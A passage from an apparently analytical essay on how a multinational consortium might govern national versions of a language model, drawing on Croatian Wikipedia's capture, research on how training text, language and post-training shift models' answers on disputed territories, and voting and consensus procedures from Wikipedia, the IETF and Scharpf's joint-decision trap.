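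The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, a camp that the Ustasha, a Croatian fascist movement, ran during the Second World War. The Ustasha governed a puppet state of Nazi Germany at the time and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. Between 2017 and 2020, Croatian Wikipedia called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as the much lower figures of known deniers.

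### How the group took over

Kharazian and colleagues call this governance capture, in which a small, aligned group takes over a procedure and uses it for its own benefit. They borrow the idea from research on the former Soviet states, where private interests shaped the laws themselves, not just paid officials to bend existing ones. The editors in the dispute over the Holocaust in Poland had to persuade other editors on noticeboards and get through arbitration, but the Croatian group controlled who became an administrator, so complaints about its members went to their friends.

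The takeover began after the edition's founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007. For a time, one of the new leaders was almost the only active "bureaucrat", a user who can appoint and remove administrators. Another coordinated supporters in private chats on Discord and Telegram. According to an official who worked across Wikipedia's editions, this leader also installed two people in roles with access to technical data about accounts, and one of them later fabricated such data. The group cited a rule against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the edition's far-right bias. Another editor found that administrators repeatedly deleted contributions on gay and lesbian topics over points of style.

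By 2018, several Croatian historians had publicly called the edition unreliable. The situation ended mainly through the work of volunteers. By 2020, many of the administrators had lost their positions, and Wikipedia had banned the worst offenders. In a 2021 assessment, which Kharazian and colleagues quote at length, the Wikimedia Foundation described "project capture" by an organised and ideologically aligned group, and partly blamed the decision to create separate national editions.

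### Why Serbian Wikipedia largely escaped

Kharazian and colleagues call the Foundation's explanation "incomplete at best", because the Serbian and Bosnian editions were just as separate and nobody took them over. In 2022 they interviewed 15 people, including five from the Croatian edition and four from the Serbian one, and concluded that three conditions together had made capture possible.

An edition first had to be worth targeting. Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia both had many readers and a community in which national narratives mattered, while the joint edition had neither. One editor described it as a place for "outcasts", and another said it was invisible to most Croatian internet users because search engines put the national editions first.

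The next factor was early closure to newcomers. One of Serbian Wikipedia's founders recalled that at first anyone who edited for a month became an administrator, and anyone who edited for two became a bureaucrat. This brought in people who disagreed with each other, and one editor remembered an even split between liberals and right-wingers. On Croatian Wikipedia, people instead rose through personal ties to the leaders, and many others gave up and left.

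The last condition was informal governance. Serbian Wikipedia had a written procedure for removing administrators, and only accounts at least three months old could vote on them. The age requirement made it harder to rig elections with fake accounts, as the Croatian group often did. The Serbian edition also had a registered local association, which brought outside scrutiny. Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021, after the group had lost power.

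This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two editions and on memories of events that were often years old. Part of the difference may also be that more people were available to object in Serbian, which has about 7.3 million native speakers, than in Croatian, which has 4.9 million.

The Serbian edition avoided capture, but it wasn't neutral either. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica, which international courts have ruled a genocide. The researcher Richard Rogers compared how different editions covered the killings, and Kharazian and colleagues summarise his findings. The Croatian and Bosnian articles called it genocide, the English one called it a massacre, and the Dutch one focused on the "fall" of the town, which Dutch peacekeepers were supposed to protect. An early Serbian version played down the killings, and its editors later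 began undoing each other's changes.

Croatian Wikipedia was accurate about a crime by Serb forces but misleading about one by a Croatian regime. A country's own version may be quite reliable on most subjects and still fail on the ones its neighbours care about.

### Weak rules or separate versions?

Defenders of national versions can argue that weak rules, rather than separation, caused the capture of the Croatian edition. The Serbian edition supports this argument. So does English Wikipedia, which carried distorted articles on wartime Poland for years even though people of every nationality share it. A consortium could let each member keep its own version but require open recruitment, written rules and a way to remove the people in charge.

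This reply explains why one edition fell and the other didn't, but not why the people insulted by the Jasenovac article put up so little effective resistance. Serbs could read it, but they had their own encyclopedia to work on. The joint edition was by far the calmest of the four, perhaps because the people who cared most about winning had gone elsewhere. Its calm therefore offers little reassurance about a consortium that keeps a shared model alongside the national ones. If A's and B's citizens all use their own versions, few will bother to argue over the common one.

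Good rules are also harder to enforce across separate national models than across separate editions of an encyclopedia. Anyone could inspect the history of the Jasenovac article, and Wikipedia had volunteers with powers across all its editions, yet the group still kept control for about nine years. A national model is almost by definition valuable to a government, the people who work on it are usually employees rather than volunteers, and its post-training examples may be secret. If the consortium released the base model under a permissive licence, it can't take it back.

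Members would therefore need to agree at least on who may test the versions, whether their makers must publish the behaviour rules, and when the consortium may withdraw its name. A and B might find this easier to negotiate than the ownership of the island, since neither has to give up its claim. But a government that wants its own version to control how events are presented has little reason to let a neighbour inspect it.

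### The island in three versions

C's institute trains the shared base, and each country adds its own text. A's version assigns the island to A, B's assigns it to B, and C's reports both claims. All three ministries are pleased with this arrangement, but a teacher in A who wants to show her class B's case has to borrow a phone registered abroad.

The following spring, a trawler from A and a patrol boat from B collide off the island. Both crews had asked their phones whose waters they were in and received confident answers. Newspapers in each country print the reply from their country's version as evidence.

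The islanders don't have their own version. The app picks one based on the country of the user's internet connection, and the island's only cable runs to A, so they get A's. B's ministry asks C's institute to change the setting, but A's ministry asks the institute to keep it.

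## How far sources and behaviour rules change a model's answers on disputed history

B's ministry wants its archive in the corpus and its wording in the behaviour rules, but it has limited bargaining power. Where it should use that power depends on what determines a model's answers about the island. If the corpus does, B should argue about sources and sampling weights. If post-training can override the corpus, B can accept A's archive and focus on negotiating the rules. If neither has much effect, the procedures that the six views disagree about hardly matter.

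### Why comparing finished models is not enough

The obvious test is to ask models from different countries the same question. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2024) asked a range of popular models to describe many political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and examined the moral judgements in the descriptions. Models from different regions judged the same people differently, and a single model's judgements also changed with the language. The researchers concluded that a model's ideological stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview.

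That may well be true, but the comparison can't show how the worldview got into the model. Suppose A's model names A as the owner of the island and B's model names B. The two models had different corpora, different filters and different people writing the example answers, and A's app may also block certain topics. Any of these could explain the result. The comparison of SEA-LION with GPT-4 on Suharto has the same weakness. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same.

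*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models with requests that were identical except for the country they concerned. Chinese models refused much more often when that country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. The gap also appeared in models that anyone can download, so blocking in a company's app can't be the whole explanation, but the study doesn't identify which stage of development produced the refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused questions about political figures when asked in Russian. It is also uncertain which stage produced those refusals.

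### The language of the question

Language is the easiest thing to change, because the model stays exactly the same. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, built BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks which claimant a territory belongs to, in English or in the language of one of the claimants. They then counted how often the answer matched the country that controls the territory according to Wikipedia, and calculated a bias score:

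bias = (matches in the controlling country's language − matches in its rivals' languages) ÷ matches in its rivals' languages

Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 which country disputed territories belonged to. It named the controlling country 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in its rivals' languages, a relative difference, or bias, of about 22%. It said Crimea belonged to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. When told to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it named Ukraine in both languages, and its overall bias fell to about 10%. Telling it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country raised the bias to about 34%.

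These results are now out of date, but language still affects a model's answers. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the war in Ukraine. Each model rated its agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages, repeating each rating ten times. The score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so −100 is the most pro-Ukrainian result possible.

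| Language of the question | Average score of the three models |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

On average the models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but much less firmly in some. Countries whose languages had more pro-Ukrainian scores tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 countries) and to have less favourable public views of Russia (0.57 across 35 countries).

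Chupilkin suggests that propaganda in the training text may explain the pattern, but does not trace any. In a language like Sango, the score may also be closer to zero because the model understands the language poorly and gives middling ratings to both kinds of statement.

*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found near-perfect agreement across languages on statements about Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania. Answers in Hungarian differed from the rest on the population of Transylvania, which Hungary lost to Romania after the First World War. Answers in Russian differed on Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's last communist dictator.

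Differences like these are only weak evidence of the corpus's influence. A model asked in Hungarian probably draws more on Hungarian text, but post-training covers some languages far better than others, which could also explain the differences.

### Adding state media to the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, changed the training text itself. They started with Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

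- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same period
- ordinary web pages

Every copy then went through the same post-training in English and answered the same 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 trained without the extra Chinese text.

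Training on 6,400 scripted articles made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the copy trained on 64,000 web pages. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

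Since only the documents differed, this is good evidence that a corpus can change political answers. The effect is probably larger than a consortium should expect, though. Waight and colleagues added the scripted articles at the end of training, when they say text probably has more influence. Llama 2 had also been trained on hardly any other Chinese text that could offset the articles. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and don't claim that it reproduces how companies train their models.

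They also found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus of web text, shared long passages with scripted news or with articles from a Communist Party study app, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A consortium that tried to exclude banned outlets such as RT by web address could therefore miss most of the copies.

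Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable a model's answers about it were in its own language compared with English. They first audited models such as GPT-4o, then replicated the audit on the newest models available when the paper came out.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Li, Haider and colleagues looked for state media in the FineWeb corpora, which are also in OpenEuroLLM's catalogue. They counted both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These made up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English text, but 7.8% of the Belarusian and 17.8% of the Uyghur.

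Among pages from English state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump, from about 60%, happened mostly because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web text. This supports the concern that a European corpus which respects every opt-out will lean towards official sources. The figures depend on how outlets are classified, and an older classification gives a rise from 33% to 82%.

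The same paper tested how models answer when they consult state media just before answering. Models given one country's outlets moved towards that country's territorial claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. Models given the outlets of all claimants answered more consistently across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia about who controls a territory. The models tested, including GPT-4o and a small Llama 3.1, are already old, but a consortium that wants its model to consult texts on disputed subjects should still be wary of simply collecting every government's version.

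### The same base model before and after post-training

Researchers later gave BLOOM general training in following instructions and called the result BLOOMZ. On BorderLines, Li and colleagues measured a bias of 94% for the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM and 37% for the matching BLOOMZ. But BLOOMZ also answered only 50% of the English questions correctly, compared with 58% for BLOOM, so some of the drop in bias may have come from confusion rather than even-handedness.

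In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) made the same kind of comparison for seven model families from seven companies. They wrote short stories about incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers, so that a model could not appear biased towards a country just because it preferred the first answer or sided with the defender.

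Their score for China is logarithmic. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The table gives the scores in English for the four Chinese families.

| Model | Company | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
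| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen's base model was close to neutral, although Alibaba had trained it largely on Chinese text, but its chat version strongly favoured China. Post-training made three of the four Chinese families more favourable to China and all three Western ones (Mistral, Llama and Gemma) less favourable. With only seven families, a pattern this lopsided would arise by chance about one time in eight. GLM's base model behaved so unlike the others that it may already have had some post-training.

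Language and post-training can jointly affect a model's answers. The chat version of Mistral, a French company's model, rated France unfavourably in English (−1.46) but favourably in French (+0.45). The English score is unreliable, though, because the model rarely gave one of the two permitted answers in that language.

The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a preference that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out. They can't tell whether Alibaba intended the shift or caused it while training for something else, such as helpfulness. They tested only small models, and their stories left out Taiwan and Tiananmen. The size of the preference also depends on the test. Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84 when it wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing.

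Other research finds more bias in base models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports a correlation between training data and political behaviour that was already present in most base models. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured general biases after each stage of training and found that the proportion of bias was 17.8% in the base model, 35.8% after the first stage of post-training and 51.5% after the last. More than half of the base model's bias was of a kind that later training barely changed.

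Neither of those two papers is about national history, and the two that come closest cover different subjects. Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders and political system, which scripted news covers at length. Bladon and Bent asked about imaginary incidents, which no newspaper had covered. A corpus could easily lead a model to call China a democracy without making it side with China over a shot-down plane. Most likely, the corpus supplies the accounts a model can give, and post-training strongly influences which one it gives.

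### Four versions of one model on the war in Ukraine

Separate national versions depend on the idea that further training on a country's text will bring a model closer to that country's view. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested this with Google's Gemma 3 and three adaptations of it, two for Ukrainian and one for Russian. For each of ten Russian claims about Ukraine, such as that its government is a Nazi regime, the researchers asked each model how probable the claim and the opposing position were. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the opposing position, which the researchers treat as factual, when asked in Russian for a careful analysis.

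| Model | Adapted for | Average probability of the factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian, by a Bulgarian institute | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | Not adapted | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |

Saiga, the Russian version, rejected the Russian claims most firmly, and Lapa, one of the Ukrainian versions, rejected them least. Lapa also scored below the average of the four models in Ukrainian and English. On the "Nazi regime" claim, Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%, although both listed much the same facts. Saiga called the Russian arguments propaganda, whereas Lapa treated them as one side of a legitimate debate. A consortium that trains its model to report both claims could accidentally get Lapa's result, unless its rule also specifies which claims aren't worth reporting.

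Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's Ukrainian text may have contained little political argument, while Russian text includes a long record of people refuting these claims. They did not examine either corpus, so this is a guess. The percentages are also unreliable. Gemma wrote that the evidence was much stronger for the view that Ukrainians are a distinct nation, but gave that view only 35%. It gave 75% when the researchers asked more casually.

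The order of the four models might therefore change with other questions. But even this small test shows that Indonesia can't assume the Indonesian text added by Sahabat-AI's makers leads the model to describe Suharto as Indonesians would.

### What 1% of a corpus can change

A small member might supply 1% of the corpus. The effect of such a share is uncertain because none of these experiments trained a large model from scratch both with and without one, which would be very expensive. The effect is probably slight on most subjects.

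The island may be an exception, because B writes about it so much more than anyone else does. If one token in 1,000 of B's text is about the island, compared with one in 100,000 elsewhere, B would supply half of all the text about the island with only 1% of the corpus. China's scripted news is similarly concentrated. It makes up 1.64% of the documents overall but up to 24% of those on some political subjects.

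The order of training matters too. Llama 2's answers changed after further training on 6,400 articles, which at roughly 1,000 tokens each came to about 0.0003% of the two trillion tokens Meta had already used. A and B therefore each have good reason to ask for their archive to go in last. A consortium that negotiates sampling weights should also agree on the order, because otherwise the engineer who schedules the final week of training may influence the answers more than either archive does.

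B's text will also mostly affect answers in B's own language. In the Llama 2 experiment, the scripted articles changed answers most in Chinese. The effect was also fairly large in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and smaller in most of the other languages tested. An archive in B's language would mainly make the model agree with people in B, who already believe that the island is theirs. If B wants people in A to read its case, it should pay to translate its best documents into A's language and English.

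### Starting from a foreign model

A consortium that builds on someone else's model can at least choose which version to start from. The results for Qwen suggest starting from the base model, since most of the measured preference for China appeared in the training that turned it into the chat version. For the same reason, the consortium should avoid using the chat version to write its example answers. These results come from a single family of small models, so a Vietnamese partner would still have to run its own tests on the South China Sea.

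An instruction to be neutral is much easier to apply, but it only partly works. Bladon and Bent told Qwen's chat version to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. Its score for China fell from +3.09 to +1.37, which still means odds of about 4 to 1. The peacekeeper instruction likewise removed only about half of GPT-4's bias on BorderLines.

Members should test the finished model in all their languages, using open as well as multiple-choice questions. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares pairs of answers for differences in framing, severity, argument, moral reasoning and blame. Such a test could catch a model that reports both claims to the island but calls A's landing an operation and B's an invasion.

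B would therefore gain more by bargaining over the example answers than over the sampling exponent. Post-training moved Qwen from near neutrality to odds of 18 to 1, while none of these studies measured the effect of a change as small as cutting A's share of the text from 80% to 60%. B's best reason to bargain over sources is to include evidence that only B holds. If B's archive has the only record of the islanders' expulsion, the model has to get it from there, whatever the behaviour rules require it to report.

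## Which procedures reach a decision and which stall

B's bargaining over the example answers has to end before post-training starts. Whether it ends in time depends on how many members must agree and how the model will behave if they don't.

### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock divide the costs of acting as a group into two kinds. External costs are those that other people's actions impose on a member, such as an answer about the island that B hates and has to live with. Decision-making costs are the time and effort that members spend on taking part and reaching agreement. As a rule requires more votes, external costs fall and decision-making costs rise, so the best rule is the number of votes *k* that makes this sum smallest:

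total cost = external costs at *k* votes + decision-making costs at *k* votes

The book's chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* points out that a member is completely safe from external costs only if everyone has to consent. But that makes each member's consent worth as much as the whole project, so members have a reason to hide their real preferences and hold out for more. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, argues that decision-making costs fall steeply as soon as a rule requires slightly less than unanimity, because the group can replace a stubborn member's vote with another's. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20% of nearby property owners can block a change in land use. Getting four-fifths of the owners to consent is much easier than getting all of them.

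A single decider needs the least time and effort to reach a decision, which helps explain why projects with a lead institution finish. Buchanan and Tullock add that no rational person would hand important decisions to someone whose choices might harm them. A consortium can partly avoid this problem by using different rules for different decisions. One engineer can choose a file format, while a rule about the island needs far more consent because A or B could lose so much. But members also have the most to gain from holding out on those high-stakes questions.

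### Twenty members and one proposal

Suppose a consortium has 20 members, and each accepts a proposal with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them accept is *p*^20. The chance that at least *k* of them accept is

sum from *j* = *k* to 20 of [C(20, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *j*)]

where C(20, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of 20.

| Votes needed | Chance of success at *p* = 0.95 | Chance of success at *p* = 0.8 |
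|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 36% | 1% |
| 15 of 20 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| 11 of 20 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Under unanimity, even a proposal that each member is 95% likely to accept fails almost two times out of three.

Real members don't decide independently, though. If they have the same interests and information, they tend to accept or reject a proposal together. If all 20 always gave the same answer, unanimity would succeed 80% of the time at *p* = 0.8, as often as a single member says yes.

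Rival countries have the opposite effect. If A and B always vote against each other on the island, a unanimous vote is impossible. With a threshold of 15, one rival votes yes and the proposal needs 14 of the other 18 members, which happens 72% of the time at *p* = 0.8. But if A and B each bring five allies, any wording that favours one side has six certain opponents and can get at most 14 votes, one short of the threshold.

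A simple majority would break that deadlock, because the proposal would then need only five of the eight uncommitted members and would have a 94% chance of passing. But A's wording and B's would have the same chance. Whichever country got its proposal to a vote first would probably win, so the two would start fighting over the agenda.

The arithmetic also treats the proposal as fixed, but members can rewrite it until A and B both accept. Buchanan and Tullock's model of trade suggests rewriting it in small steps, because each exchange uses up part of the possible gain and leaves less to win by holding out. A and B could first agree that the model will report both claims, then settle the order, then the length. If they negotiate everything as one package, each has a reason to block the parts they like until they get the rest.

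### What happens if nobody agrees

A voting rule can work well or badly depending on what follows a failed vote. Suppose A and B rate three possible answers out of ten:

| Answer about the island | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Names A as the owner | 10 | 0 |
| Reports both claims | 6 | 7 |
| Declines to answer | 2 | 3 |

If the model will decline to answer unless two countries with competing claims agree, both gain by accepting an answer that includes both claims. If the current model already names country A, any change makes A worse off, and under unanimity A can keep the current answer by voting no.

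Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, argues that theorists of collective choice had generally neglected the "default condition", meaning what happens when members fail to agree. When governments first negotiate a common policy, each remains free to act alone if they fail to agree, so they join only if they expect to gain or somebody compensates them. Once the policy exists, it stays in force if they fail to agree on a change. Under unanimity, it survives as long as one member prefers it, even if circumstances have changed and it no longer serves its original purpose.

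Scharpf's main European example is the common agricultural policy, which guaranteed farmers high prices and produced huge surpluses at the expense of taxpayers and consumers. West Germany was a large net contributor, but it had insisted on high prices to protect its own farmers. By the time the Germans understood how fast the cost would grow, they could no longer change the policy without everyone else's agreement. Scharpf found a similar pattern inside West Germany, where the federal government needed the consent of the states for much of what it did. The joint decision trap is also hard to reform from within. *No Exit from the Joint Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 2005) describes how a commission set up in 2003 to change German federalism failed to agree on constitutional reforms.

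Scharpf thought unanimity could still work if members treated a decision as a common problem, but that in Germany and the European Community members mostly bargained for their own advantage. Open confrontation works even worse, except for members who want to preserve the status quo.

A consortium is less bound by past decisions than a state, because its members can leave more easily and models go out of date so quickly that members can revisit old questions with each new version. But engineers often copy the old settings into the new version, so B should negotiate the island rule before the first release, while A also has something to lose if they fail to agree.

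### Why a third of Wikipedia's requests went stale

Wikipedia's requests for comment are the best-measured example of a consensus procedure that stalls. Zhang (2019), in *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, describes a study led by Jane Im that collected 7,316 of them from English Wikipedia between 2011 and 2017. The researchers could classify 7,087 by how they ended:

| Outcome | Number | Share |
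|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor wrote a closing statement | 4,086 | 57.7% |
| An editor ended the request without a statement | 672 | 9.5% |
| Nobody ended it, and a bot removed its label | 2,329 | 32.9% |

The last group probably includes some disputes that had ended. The researchers relied on who removed the label, and participants sometimes forget to remove it after reaching an obvious agreement. In a random sample of 40 unclosed requests, four had a consensus so clear that a closer seemed unnecessary.

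The successful requests were slow too. Those with a formal closing statement took about 46 days on average, including almost 17 days between the end of the discussion and its formal close. A consortium whose supercomputer slot starts in a month could lose half that month to the same delay.

To find out why requests went stale, the researchers interviewed ten of the most frequent closers. Six mentioned discussions that were too complicated to make sense of, and six said a closer sometimes needs to know the subject. Others avoided threads full of bickering, or threads where they suspected a participant was using several fake accounts. One closer remembered thinking about the most heated disputes, "That needs one of Wikipedia's big names to close." Another admitted to skipping disputes that would affect only a small part of an article with perhaps 15 readers a day.

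Closers also have a reputation to protect. After one closer settled an argument between two large factions, opponents used the decision against that closer's application for a position. In a consortium, an engineer from C who hopes to work in A one day might be just as reluctant to record that A has lost.

Of the 40 unclosed requests, 14 had drawn complaints about the person who opened them, for instance for asking a vague or biased question.

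The team also trained a program to predict which requests would go stale, using 61 features such as the length of the thread and the experience of the participants. With the whole discussion available, the best version was right 75.3% of the time, a modest improvement on the 67.2% achieved by always predicting that a request would end properly. When a request had only just opened, the program did about as well as that simple guess. A week later its accuracy was above 70%, according to Zhang, though MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* gives 75% for the first week. Requests with more comments were slightly less likely to be resolved, and those with experienced participants slightly more likely. Organisers could use such a prediction to bring in more people before a discussion stalls.

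These figures are almost a decade old, but more recent accounts describe similar problems. Lodewijk (2026), in *We need to innovate with Wikimedia decision-making*, writes that the larger Wikipedias have hardly changed many of their policies since the early 2000s. Editors can add a rule for a new problem but find it very hard to agree on rethinking an old one, as Scharpf's theory would predict. Lodewijk, a long-standing editor of the Dutch edition, blames a format in which editors have to generate ideas, refine the wording, measure support, change minds and make the outcome legitimate, all in one thread.

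Decisions stall for different reasons in large and small communities. On a large wiki, nobody can read everything. On a small one, a discussion may end without a decision because nobody replies, and a single dissenter can outlast the few people who are there. Most consortia are closer to the small wiki. If only four people work on the behaviour rules, one determined delegate can wear out the other three.

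### A committee that needed everyone's permission

Wikipedia's Mediation Committee was meant for disputes too complicated for a public thread. It could take a case only if all the parties agreed to participate, and its decisions didn't bind them. Any party could leave halfway, and *Requests for mediation/Archive 28* lists a 2013 case that failed because somebody withdrew. After the mediator of another case stopped responding, the chair closed it in 2014 as "successful or stale (unclear which)".

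In an October 2018 discussion archived at Wikipedia's *Village pump (proposals)*, an editor called Beeblebrox proposed closing the committee, which had had only five cases in three years. Beeblebrox pointed out that its last recorded success was over two years old and that the chair did almost all the work, mostly turning away cases that had not yet been through simpler procedures. The low number of cases therefore partly reflects strict entry rules.

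The chair, TransporterMan, replied that complex disputes can take months, while the main alternative, a noticeboard, was designed for disputes that volunteers can resolve within 14 days. He proposed making participation compulsory, though no one would have to accept a settlement. Anyone who refused to take part in good faith would have to stay out of the dispute and not edit the disputed part of the article. Beeblebrox objected that the committee chose its own members, so the community had never given them such power.

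The editor who closed the month-long discussion found a strong consensus for abolishing the Mediation Committee. *Farewell, Mediation Committee* (Pythoncoder, 2018) reports that supporters thought requests for comment worked better. They may have been right, although a third of those requests went stale.

A consortium that relies on voluntary mediation should expect the same difficulty. If the current model names member A as the owner of a disputed island, A has no reason to take part in mediation. TransporterMan's proposal would help, because a member could no longer get its way by staying away. Members would be more likely to accept the proposal if it were part of a contract they all signed before knowing who would benefit from a delay.

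### How a stalled dispute ends

Sometimes a stall leaves the question open. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) reports that on Wikidata, the database of facts that Wikipedia's editions share, a dispute without consensus may stay inactive for long periods, or an uninvolved editor may close it as unresolved. This does little harm if the question is whether to add a new kind of entry. A released model can't leave a question open, because any response it gives, including a refusal, is an answer.

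In other cases, the default stays in place because one side loses nothing by waiting. AGK, an editor who wanted to reform Wikipedia's Mediation Committee, described disputes that drag on until somebody loses their temper and an administrator blocks that person. The article then stays as it was, which Wikipedia treats as "consensus by default". Delay can also protect people who already control a procedure, as it did on Croatian Wikipedia. One side may get everything it wanted without any decision being recorded.

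Staff can also settle a matter while others are still discussing it. In late 2018, after intruders had taken over several administrators' accounts, Wikipedia's editors debated whether administrators should be able to unblock themselves and considered three options. Four days into the discussion, Pythoncoder reports, developers changed the software so that administrators could no longer unblock themselves unless they had placed the block. There was a good case for acting quickly because compromised accounts were unblocking themselves, but anyone who preferred another option now had to argue against a change already in place.

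This kind of decision is the hardest to notice in model building, because one person can change a sampling weight or a few hundred example answers in an afternoon. BigScience's chairs at least asked openly when they wanted a core organiser to decide. A consortium can require the same openness by having staff record any such change, give a reason and set a date for members to review it. This takes very little time and leaves the objector free to continue.

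### Deadlines and stated defaults

A deadline can end a stalled discussion without producing a decision. Wikipedia's bot, for example, removes the label from an inactive request after 30 days and leaves the dispute undecided. Deadlines also favour whoever prefers the default, since that side only has to keep talking until the date arrives. A short deadline can keep out objections from members who write slowly in English or need a ministry's approval, and who would have objected given another week. The countdown would be fairer if it started only after everybody had the proposal in a language they read well.

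A deadline works much better if the members have already agreed on what happens when it passes. They should choose a default that neither rival likes much, so both have a reason to negotiate. In the example above, the model would decline to answer. This default silences neither A nor B in the discussion, but it makes the model less useful to users, and a country that wants nobody to discuss the island will be happy with it.

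Members could also let each behaviour rule expire with the next release unless they renew it. This would stop one country from keeping an outdated rule forever by vetoing any change. But it would also let one country end a good rule by refusing to renew it, so the consortium would have to specify what replaces an expired rule. Otherwise, the model may go back to whatever it learned from the corpus.

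### Closers and narrower questions

A neutral closer can decide without waiting for the last objector to give in, but finding one is difficult. On Wikipedia, 759 people closed requests over seven years, and 57% of them closed only one. In a consortium of three countries, the only candidates without a claim to the island may be C's staff, but they want the project finished. Naming someone from another consortium before any dispute begins would be better.

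It may be better for two people to close a discussion than one. Four of the ten interviewees had good experiences of closing a discussion jointly, and one said a colleague had corrected their reading of it. Joint closing usually takes more work because each person reads the whole thread, but a rule about a war justifies a few extra hours.

Closers overrule people, but silence them only by ignoring what they said. Written reasons and a right to appeal make it harder to ignore people. English Wikipedia editors keep a list of contested closures, which has 80 entries from 2011 to mid-2017. Reviewers upheld 40% of those closures, while 25% were withdrawn, overturned or otherwise changed. Because people mostly challenge doubtful closures, these figures are weak evidence about closers in general, but they show that an appeal can succeed.

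A closer's work is easier when the question is narrow. People can answer "Should the model name both claimants in its first sentence?" in a week, but they could argue indefinitely about "How should the model treat the island?" On some narrow questions, almost any decision is better than none. In October 2025, an editor on Wikipedia's discussions for discussion page, where closers ask each other for advice, wrote that either of two options "would be better than letting this discussion stay unclosed", and another editor closed it within three days. The order in which the model names the two claimants is probably a similar question.

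If the organisers narrow the question to the order of names, B's main grievance, the expulsion of the islanders, disappears from the agenda without anyone having rejected it. This silences B more thoroughly than losing a vote would. Each member should therefore be able to add one question to the list, and the group should have to answer it before it closes the matter.

### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body, can go ahead over an objection without a vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that rough consensus, like BigScience's version, requires a group to address every objection but not to accommodate it. The chair must judge whether the group really considered each objection and had a good reason to proceed. Anyone who disagrees with the chair's finding can appeal.

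The chair should ask whether anyone can't live with choice A, rather than whether everyone is OK with it. Somebody will always prefer something else, but asking what people can't live with brings out the serious problems. The chair then asks for reasons, and the group either changes the proposal or explains why it won't.

Two of Resnick's examples show that the number of supporters matters little. In the first, a hundred people support a new protocol, but nobody answers a few people's objection that it will congest the network. There is no consensus, even if all hundred repeat that the document is ready. In the second, five experts have answered a colleague's objection, and he recruits a hundred people, mostly from his own company, to repeat it. The recruits have nothing to add when the chair asks for their reasons, so the chair can find rough consensus despite their opposition.

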